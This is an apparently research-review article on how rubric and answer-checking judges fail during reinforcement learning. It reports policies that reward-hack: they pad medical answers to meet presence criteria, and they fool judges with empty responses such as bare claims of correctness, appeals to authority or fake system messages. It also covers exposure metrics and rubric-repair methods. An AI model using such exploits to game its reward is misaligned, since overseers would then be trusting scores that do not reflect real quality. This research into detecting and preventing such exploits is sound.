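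Even without those compound criteria, the leading judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as enough. In a simplified example based on a real case, a user asks an agent for a secret key, and the agent's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal either the key or the rule. The agent refuses but cites the rule. The criterion requires the agent to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its instructions, but the judge passes the response because the agent kept the key secret. Judges also made the opposite mistake, failing work for lacking something the criterion did not require.

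A stricter prompt does not reliably fix this. When Peng and colleagues told judges to pass a criterion only if the work met it explicitly and completely, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on coding rose by 8.5 points, but Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2. They tested this on a fifth of the data, which would include only about 30 unmet coding criteria, so a few verdicts could account for much of either change.

Checking several criteria in one request saves money, and Mahmoud and colleagues' verifiers marked the whole rubric this way. It probably did little harm there, since marking each medical criterion separately changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points. But in the coding sessions, every judge Peng and colleagues tested became less accurate when checking four or five criteria at once, often by more than 10 points.

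Using judges from different companies may help more. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar overall accuracy, but on average only 16 per cent of their errors on reports and 21 per cent on coding sessions overlapped. This supports using a mixed panel to check a training verifier. Asking one judge the same question three to five times and taking the majority verdict also raised accuracy, but further votes added little. Repetition removes random errors but not those a judge makes every time, which are also the easiest for a policy to learn to exploit.

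## Training against a rubric: criteria met by worse answers

Even a verifier that made no mistakes would reward only what the rubric lists, so a policy could earn more reward while its answers got worse in ways the rubric does not cover. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this with the medical policy they had trained under their strong verifier, which marked criteria about as accurately as the frontier judges.

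### The same judges with and without the rubric

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the model's answers to 500 medical questions before and after training. With the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of the questions, but without it they chose the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent.

Excluding ties, the judges reached a majority verdict both with and without the rubric on 432 questions. The trained model won with the rubric on 373 of these, and the judges preferred it without the rubric on 18 per cent of those 373. On the 59 questions where the starting model won with the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model without it on 14 per cent. Winning with the rubric therefore barely predicted which answer the same judges would prefer without it.

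The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The last column shows results from repeating the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
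| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On HealthBench, the verdicts with and without the rubric were more closely related. The judges without a rubric preferred the trained model on 51 per cent of the questions it had won on the rubric and on 26 per cent of those it had lost.

A stronger verifier reduced the harm. With the weak verifier, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong one, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31, figures that apparently come from GPT-5.4 alone. Even with the strong verifier, the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of the science comparisons made without a rubric.

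### Where the rubric's weight lies

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the criteria reward. They had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions into two types. Presence criteria reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Absence criteria reward it for being correct or for leaving something out. The table gives each type's share of the total weight and how much of that weight the model earned before and after training.

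| Type of criterion | Class | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
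| Contains no errors | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something forbidden | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Presence criteria carry 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, which added about 13.4 points out of 100 to the score. The share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent, which lowered the score by less than 0.2 points. If the trained model had failed every absence criterion, that loss would have been only 4.4 points, and the score would still have been about 9 points higher than before training.

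The imbalance arises because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or go off topic. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers more errors, but it is graded only yes or no. Once a response contains one false statement, further false statements don't lower its score on that criterion.

The trained model's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, and they contained more factual claims and more false ones. Its individual claims do not seem to have become less accurate. When its answers to a question met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of false claims hardly changed (−0.01).

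Length alone could therefore account for much of the fall in factual correctness. The judges' instructions base that rating on the number of false claims: 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. If 8 per cent of claims are false, an answer with 25 claims contains two errors on average and an answer with 50 contains four. The longer answer would score 3 instead of 5, even though its claims are just as reliable. However, a patient who relies on the longer answer would still face twice as many errors.

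This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at eight points in training, which controls for question difficulty. But answer length, the number of claims and the number of criteria met all rose during training, so they would be correlated even if none of them caused the others. A proper test would train several policies on rubrics that differ only in how they divide the weight. They name such experiments as a next step.

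The HealthBench comparison can't replace that test. Overall quality fell less on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5 per cent of the weight. But that weighting can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges who rated overall quality never saw them.

### Whether the judges without a rubric are right

A judge without a rubric has its own biases, so its preference doesn't prove that an answer is better. The best-known bias, toward long answers, would have favored the trained model here. But the judges' instructions may have worked against that model by ranking a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. No physician or patient compared the two models' answers, and some patients might well prefer the fuller ones.

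Judges without a rubric sometimes prefer the trained model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, trained three small models on rubrics that a language model had written directly from each question. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 chose the better of two answers, all three models still improved by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points after a correction for length. The result was less favourable in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), where training on fixed rubrics written by people improved every measure except the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, which fell from 28.2 to 26.9 per cent.

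Evidence from human judges is scarce, and the clearest example favours rubric training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts compared research plans from a model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0 per cent of cases (± 5.3 points) and rated it higher on both soundness and meeting requirements. The experts also marked the plans against the rubric, so their preferences may not have been independent of it. Extra detail may also improve a research plan more than it improves an answer to a patient.

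Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics brought the judgments of models of every size closer to human preferences, with the largest gains for small models. But a rubric that helps a judge rank ordinary responses can still fail on responses from a policy that has learned to score well on it.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that practising lawyers recovered the intended quality order of legal documents much better by choosing between two documents than by scoring them against a rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. The gap was smaller for individual judgments, where 66.9 per cent of the choices matched the intended order, against 54.2 per cent for the rubric. Choosing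 also took less than half as long as scoring, and language-model judges showed the same pattern.

The rubrics in that study failed even though they penalized invented facts and irrelevant material. But the study took the "right" order from the prompts that produced the documents, not from an independent measure of legal quality. People may also find it easier to compare two documents than to score one, with or without a rubric. None of the documents came from a model trained on a rubric.

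*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that the answers people wrote for HealthBench do not score highly on HealthBench's own expert-written rubrics, but gives no figures or explanation. Doctors may answer only the question, while the rubrics give credit for much more. Physicians could test Mahmoud and colleagues' result directly by comparing the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing the rubric.

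### Penalties that favour saying nothing

No criterion in Mahmoud and colleagues' training rubrics had a negative weight, so an obvious fix is to add penalties for faults. The effect of adding them depends on how they enter the score.

Mahmoud and colleagues rescored their starting model's HealthBench answers with their own formula, which gives credit for avoided faults, and the average score rose from 0.212 to 0.474. The two figures imply that penalties make up about a third of the total weight. A blank answer would therefore score about 0.33 if it triggered no penalties, and somewhat less in practice because some HealthBench criteria penalise omissions, such as failing to mention warning signs.

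In training, this free credit matters less than it seems to. Only differences between responses to the same question count, so an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. What can push a policy towards silence is the size of the penalties. Suppose a statement earns $w$ points if it is right and costs $v$ points if it is wrong, but the rubric lists that particular error only with probability $d$. A policy that is right with probability $q$ gains on average by adding the statement if

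$$q > \frac{d\,v}{w+d\,v}$$

If a correct statement earns 5 points, a wrong one loses 5, and the rubric lists every error, a statement is worth adding when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If the rubric lists only one error in ten, that threshold falls to 9 per cent, and the policy scores best by including almost anything that might earn credit. If the rubric lists every error and each loses 20 points, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, so a model that was 70 per cent sure of the correct treatment would do better to leave it out.

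In the extreme case, an empty response can earn the best possible score. The scoring rule in *EvoRubric* (2026) gives scores from −1 to 1 and allows a set that contains only negative criteria. The highest possible score on such a set is 0, and an empty response earns it by committing none of the faults. An answer can score higher than an empty response only if the set also includes positive criteria.

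*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) subtracts the credit an answer gets just for avoiding faults, which returns the reward to HealthBench's rule and gives a blank answer a score of 0. The full method also raises negative scores to 0, so a poor attempt can't score below a blank answer. The drawback is that a harmful answer that meets none of the positive criteria can score the same as a blank one.

A badly worded penalty can also lower the scores of good answers. A negative criterion subtracts points when a response meets it, so if it reads "does not invent a source" instead of "invents a source", every response that doesn't invent a source loses points. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) warns against this mistake in its instructions to the model that writes the criteria.

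### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can't cover habits that a policy picks up later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses. Two versions of this method produced policies that won 54.0 and 55.0 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval. A version that drew new criteria from single responses won 48.1 per cent, perhaps because differences between two responses are easier to notice than faults in one.

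New criteria can also contradict old ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* found that its generator sometimes produced conflicting criteria. If one criterion rewards a feature and another penalises it, the difference between two responses' scores can shrink or disappear, and the policy learns little from them. The paper adds that changing rubrics may help less when responses are only a label and a few sentences, because such responses can differ in fewer ways.

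Fan and Yoon revise existing criteria between stages of training. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives, but the judge awards the point even though the model only remarks that guidelines differ by region and gives no schedule. That remark arguably satisfies a criterion worded "considers the patient's location", and changing the wording to "asks for the patient's location" removes the ambiguity. Fan and Yoon accept a revision only if it improves agreement with a separate set of verdicts and a review finds that the requirement itself has not changed. Without these checks, the rubric could drift towards whatever the policy already does.

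They also give more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop an optional point from outweighing an essential one. Compared with training against a fixed judge, their method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, depending on the model. On HealthBench-Hard the gain was only 2.5 to 3.2 points. These gains come from the whole method, which also has the judge check each credit for evidence and tests whether a second model can answer factual questions from the response alone. All of this makes grading take more computation.

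### Repairing the rubric before training

RubricArmor, the method in *Rubric Armor*, looks for loopholes in a rubric before any policy can exploit them. One model writes a response meant to pass every criterion despite a serious fault. The verifier confirms that the response earns full marks, and a separate judge confirms the fault. Another model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only for "Paris", so a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repair adds a check on the extra claim.

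The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better. Average accuracy rose from 70.1 to 77.1 per cent, against 74.0 for the best earlier method. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark. When the attacking model only described faults that a response might have, instead of writing an actual bad response, average accuracy reached just 71.7 per cent, and accuracy on one set of difficult chat questions fell from 74.7 to 69.1. The researchers suggest that repairs aimed at unconfirmed faults can penalise valid answers.

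Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. Length explains part of the gain. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 11.9 points before correcting for length and 4.7 points after, although the two gains were nearly equal for the smallest model. GPT-4.1 judged all of these comparisons, so they are only indirect evidence that the repairs prevent reward hacking. Each rubric also requires many calls to language models, and a mistaken criticism can end up in the rubric.

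*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) repairs rubrics meant for use across many questions. An attacking model writes responses that should score highly on a criterion while violating its intent. An attack succeeds if the judge gives the response at least 7 out of 10 and another model, which does not see the score, labels it as violating that intent. A repair model then proposes edits, such as a cap on the score or a list of things that deserve no credit. The table shows the results with and without a limit on how much an edit may reduce agreement between judges. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect.

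| Rubrics | Attack success rate | Agreement between judges | Accuracy on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Repaired, with the limit | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Repaired, without the limit | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

The repairs closed some loopholes but did not make the judge's choices any more like people's, and more than a third of the attacks still succeeded under the limit. A different repair, which kept only criteria on which people's preferred responses scored higher, raised accuracy to 68.6 per cent but left the attack success rate at 43.2 per cent. The attack success rates are uncertain, because when three people checked responses that the model had labelled as exploits, a majority agreed with the label for 72.7 per cent of them. Roy and colleagues did not train a policy on the repaired rubrics.

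*Rubricon* has a model write deliberately weak responses and turns any faults the rubric misses into new criteria. It then removes a criterion if a language model finds that an evasive or weak response could meet it, or if a weaker model's responses meet it noticeably more often than a stronger model's. Tkachenko and colleagues tested this by ranking eight models' responses with the generated rubric and with an expert-written one. Adding criteria from the weak responses raised the average correlation between the two rankings from 0.362 to 0.388. Pruning raised it from 0.395 to 0.408 and cut the average rubric from 31.0 to 26.7 criteria.

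Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest a risk in pruning criteria by model strength. If the stronger model writes longer answers, the weaker one may meet a brevity criterion more often, and Rubricon could then discard one of the few criteria that limit length.

After training with rewards based on Rubricon's rubrics, a Qwen3.5-9B model scored 20.5 per cent higher than before on unseen HealthBench questions, and 4.5 per cent higher than the same model trained on rubrics from the strongest rival method. The answers were graded with physicians' rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues' model also improved when graded this way, but judges without a rubric came to favour its answers less, so it is unclear whether Rubricon's model gave better answers or only more complete ones.

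## Which errors of an answer-checking judge a trained model exploits first

When the rubric verifiers that Mahmoud and colleagues tested gave undeserved credit, the response usually at least addressed the topic. Some judges that compare a response with a reference answer have a narrower task but still accept responses that contain no answer, such as a bare claim of correctness. A policy that learns to write such responses can stop attempting the questions.

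### Responses that contain no answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave an early report of the problem, which they found by accident, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. While they were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. After training, 94 per cent of the model's responses to new questions were the same short opening phrase with no solution after it. The judge marked about 90 per cent of all the model's responses correct.

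They then gave a range of judges ten fixed responses to questions from five collections. The responses had no content, so every acceptance was an error. The table shows the results alongside each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement).

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one collection | Agreement with people |
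|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people better than Qwen2.5-7B did, but it accepted five times as many empty responses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the response. In support of this explanation, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting empty responses from 87.6 per cent to zero on school arithmetic. The rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

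A judge's false positive rate depends heavily on its prompt, so a measured rate applies only to that model with that prompt. Huang and colleagues tested the same Qwen2.5-72B with a prompt that left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. The judge accepted an average of 1.2 per cent of their adversarial responses, although these responses also differed somewhat from the ones Zhao and colleagues used.

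Retraining also helped. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments incorrect and added them to a judge's training data. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1 per cent of the empty responses, and its agreement with people was 0.90. The training data included none of the ten test responses, though many of the fragments were similar openings.

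### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to check mathematical answers, which improved its precision and recall on ordinary responses but did not prevent a policy from exploiting it. After about 450 training iterations with this judge, the policy's reward suddenly rose while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy fell. The policy had learned to earn reward by writing a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish.

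The original DeepSeek model was less accurate, and in direct tests it accepted many empty responses (23.6 per cent of those made of stray symbols, against 29.5 per cent for the fine-tuned version). Yet no policy exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policies were not strong enough to find its weaknesses. They also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, a judge that gives its verdict without writing its reasoning beforehand. The judge had accepted almost none of the adversarial responses, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

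Other work also suggests that the type of error matters as well as its frequency. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers corrupted an exact verifier in seven ways, each affecting a single stage, and trained 4-billion-parameter policies against the corrupted versions. They report that policies exploited two structurally different verifiers that erred towards acceptance, one more severely than the other.

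### Exposure

A judge's error has no effect on training unless the policy writes a response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine two rates for each kind of empty response, which they call a pattern. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, produces the pattern at rate $p$, and the judge accepts it at rate $f$, the pattern's exposure is

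$$N\,p\,f$$

This is the expected number of rewarded responses of that kind per step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues measured $f$ by submitting one fixed response of each kind for 471 problems, and $p$ by sampling about 4,000 responses from the policy before training. They used 256 responses per step.

In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the judge, the two main patterns both claimed that the answer was correct. One appealed to the writer's own authority, and the other mentioned a proof without giving it.

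| | Appeal to authority | Mention of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's responses | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Expected number in 256 responses | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Share the judge accepts | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure (rewarded responses per step) | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The policy exploited the appeal to authority first, from step 60, because it wrote that pattern more often, even though the judge was more easily fooled by the mention of a proof. But the policy doesn't always exploit the more frequent pattern first. In two other runs, it wrote fake system messages somewhat more often than mentions of a proof, but the judge accepted the mentions three times as often as the messages, and the policy exploited the mentions first.

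The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, hardly ever wrote empty responses, so before 33 of the runs Lyu and colleagues trained it to produce them. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by examples of 14 patterns. Each pattern made up between 0.3 and 4 per cent of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares so that a pattern was rare in some runs and common in others. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted responses of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

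The trained models exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. The pattern they exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only 6 and the highest production rate in only 2. These runs are not fully independent, because they started from three fine-tuned policies.

The false positive rate predicted whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all almost as well as exposure did. Lyu and colleagues scored each predictor by the chance that its value is higher for an exploited pattern than for an unexploited one. On the 24 runs with the four core judges, that chance was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false positive rate, and 0.379 for the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, which is worse than guessing.

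They also retested the two judges from Huang and colleagues' puzzle, using the same starting policies for both. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63 and 61 per cent of problems, while the original accepted them on 13 and 37 per cent. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Huang and colleagues had averaged over groups of similar responses, which made the two judges look more alike. The comparison shows the value of measuring false positives on the exact responses a policy writes. It does not test whether exposure predicts exploitation better than the false positive rate does, because the starting policies were the same.

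Higher exposure also led to earlier exploitation. Across the 12 runs, the step $t$ at which exploitation began was related to exposure $x$ by approximately

$$t = \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

Doubling the exposure therefore roughly halved the wait, as expected if a policy needs a few hundred rewarded examples to learn a pattern. For the appeal to authority, the formula gives step 82, somewhat later than the observed step 60. Exploitation also began early in the other five runs with two planted patterns, though all six results fell within the range that Lyu and colleagues had recorded before training.

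Blocking a single loophole gave little protection. In four further runs, a rule rejected one pattern regardless of the judge's verdict. Two of these runs blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, and the policy exploited another one instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Exposure correctly predicted which of the remaining patterns the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs, while the false positive rate did so in none.

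### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues trained policies either on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, or on easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. Across 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, policies exploited the judge in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. The judges accepted empty responses equally often on both sets, so their false positive rates don't explain the difference.

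The explanation lies in how Group Relative Policy Optimization scales rewards. It divides each response's difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses to a problem, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20 per cent of responses to hard problems, which gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64 per cent, which gives an advantage of about 0.7. An accepted empty response therefore changes the policy much more when most of the other responses have failed.

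The judge also rejects some empty responses, and each rejection makes the pattern less likely. On average, a pattern becomes more likely only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. An appeal to authority that passes 61 per cent of the time does far better than the average response to a hard problem, but slightly worse than the average response to an easy one. Exposure leaves out this comparison, and some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 without spreading. A score that included the comparison ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3 per cent of the time.

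*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held the false positive rate constant, varied how many of 64 questions had the same wrong answer accepted by the judge, and derived a related condition for that answer to spread. If training on one question affects the others in a similar way, the answer spreads when enough of its probability falls on questions where the judge accepts it, relative to the model's pass rate. Empty responses can meet this condition easily because the same text may work on almost any question.

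The same comparison explains why the first exploited pattern may not last. Once most responses use it, the average acceptance rate rises to that pattern's own rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain on it. In four two-pattern runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the lower false positive rate. In three of them, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. In the fourth, shown in the table, the policy had stopped mentioning proofs before this could happen.

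The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the gap.

### Limits of the evidence on exposure

Lyu and colleagues tested one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Before they planted the patterns, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03, whereas the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main runs was 1.92. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The timing formula predicts exploitation after roughly 10,000 steps, but it is unlikely to be reliable so far outside the range of the data.

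The policies trained by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues learned to write empty responses without any planting. Both groups used 7-billion-parameter models, which may have written such responses more often from the start. Lyu and colleagues did not test exposure on a policy that discovered a loophole unaided, so it is uncertain whether measuring exposure would have revealed those cases in advance. An audit can also cover only the patterns someone thought to include.

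Gupta and Joshi review experiments that support the same idea by planting flaws in the verifier. On arithmetic tasks, the loss of accuracy depended on how often the policy initially used the text that triggered the flaw, multiplied by the advantage it gained from doing so. One trigger reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent, but the policy never exploited another that worked only half the time.

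Some newer judges have fewer of these weaknesses. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 test responses on at most 1.5 per cent of problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one of them on 84.7 per cent and the rest on at most 3.2 per cent. A policy that often writes that one response can exploit the judge, even though the judge's average acceptance rate would look reassuringly low.

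### Right answers reached by unsound methods

Rule-based programs seldom accept an empty response, but they reject some correct answers. Even a judge that compares final answers perfectly can reward a solution that doesn't show the skill the question is meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies solutions that reach the reference answer but replace an essential step with a guess, a search or an unsupported claim.

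In one chemistry example from Ren and colleagues, a model has to identify a thallium salt that is 81 per cent metal by mass. It recalls thallium sulphate, confirms that the percentage fits and stops. A sound solution would also have ruled out the carbonate (87 per cent) and the nitrate (77 per cent). In a more debatable example, a model has to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, and it searches near the sixth root of that number. They count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory, but a number has only one prime factorisation, so the search proves the answer.

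A panel of language models looked for such shortcuts without seeing the reference answer. It flagged 2.2 per cent of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3 per cent of those to competition problems and 37.4 per cent of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions. Among correct answers to problems in the two harder groups, the flagged share ranged from 8.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 per cent for GPT-4.1.

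These figures are rough. On 300 solutions labelled by specialists, the panel agreed with the specialists 75.4 per cent of the time. It found 61 per cent of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but at those error rates the panel would undercount shortcuts only where their true share exceeded about 30 per cent. However, the 300 solutions included an unusually large number of suspicious ones, and correcting for this with an earlier detector raised the estimates in all three subjects.

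Ren and colleagues also told three models that shortcuts were forbidden and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, while the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. Most of the lost marks had therefore come from flagged solutions, but the instructions also reduced the number of sound ones.

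Ren and colleagues conjecture that models may learn to guess when they are stuck because reinforcement learning that rewards a matching final answer gives a lucky guess as much credit as a derivation, and more than an admission of failure. They did not train any models to test this. Their comparison of successive versions doesn't settle it either, because the versions probably differed in much more than their rewards. The flagged share fell with each new GPT and Gemini model they tested, but for Claude Opus it fell from 50.3 to 20.4 per cent and then rose to 35.2 per cent.
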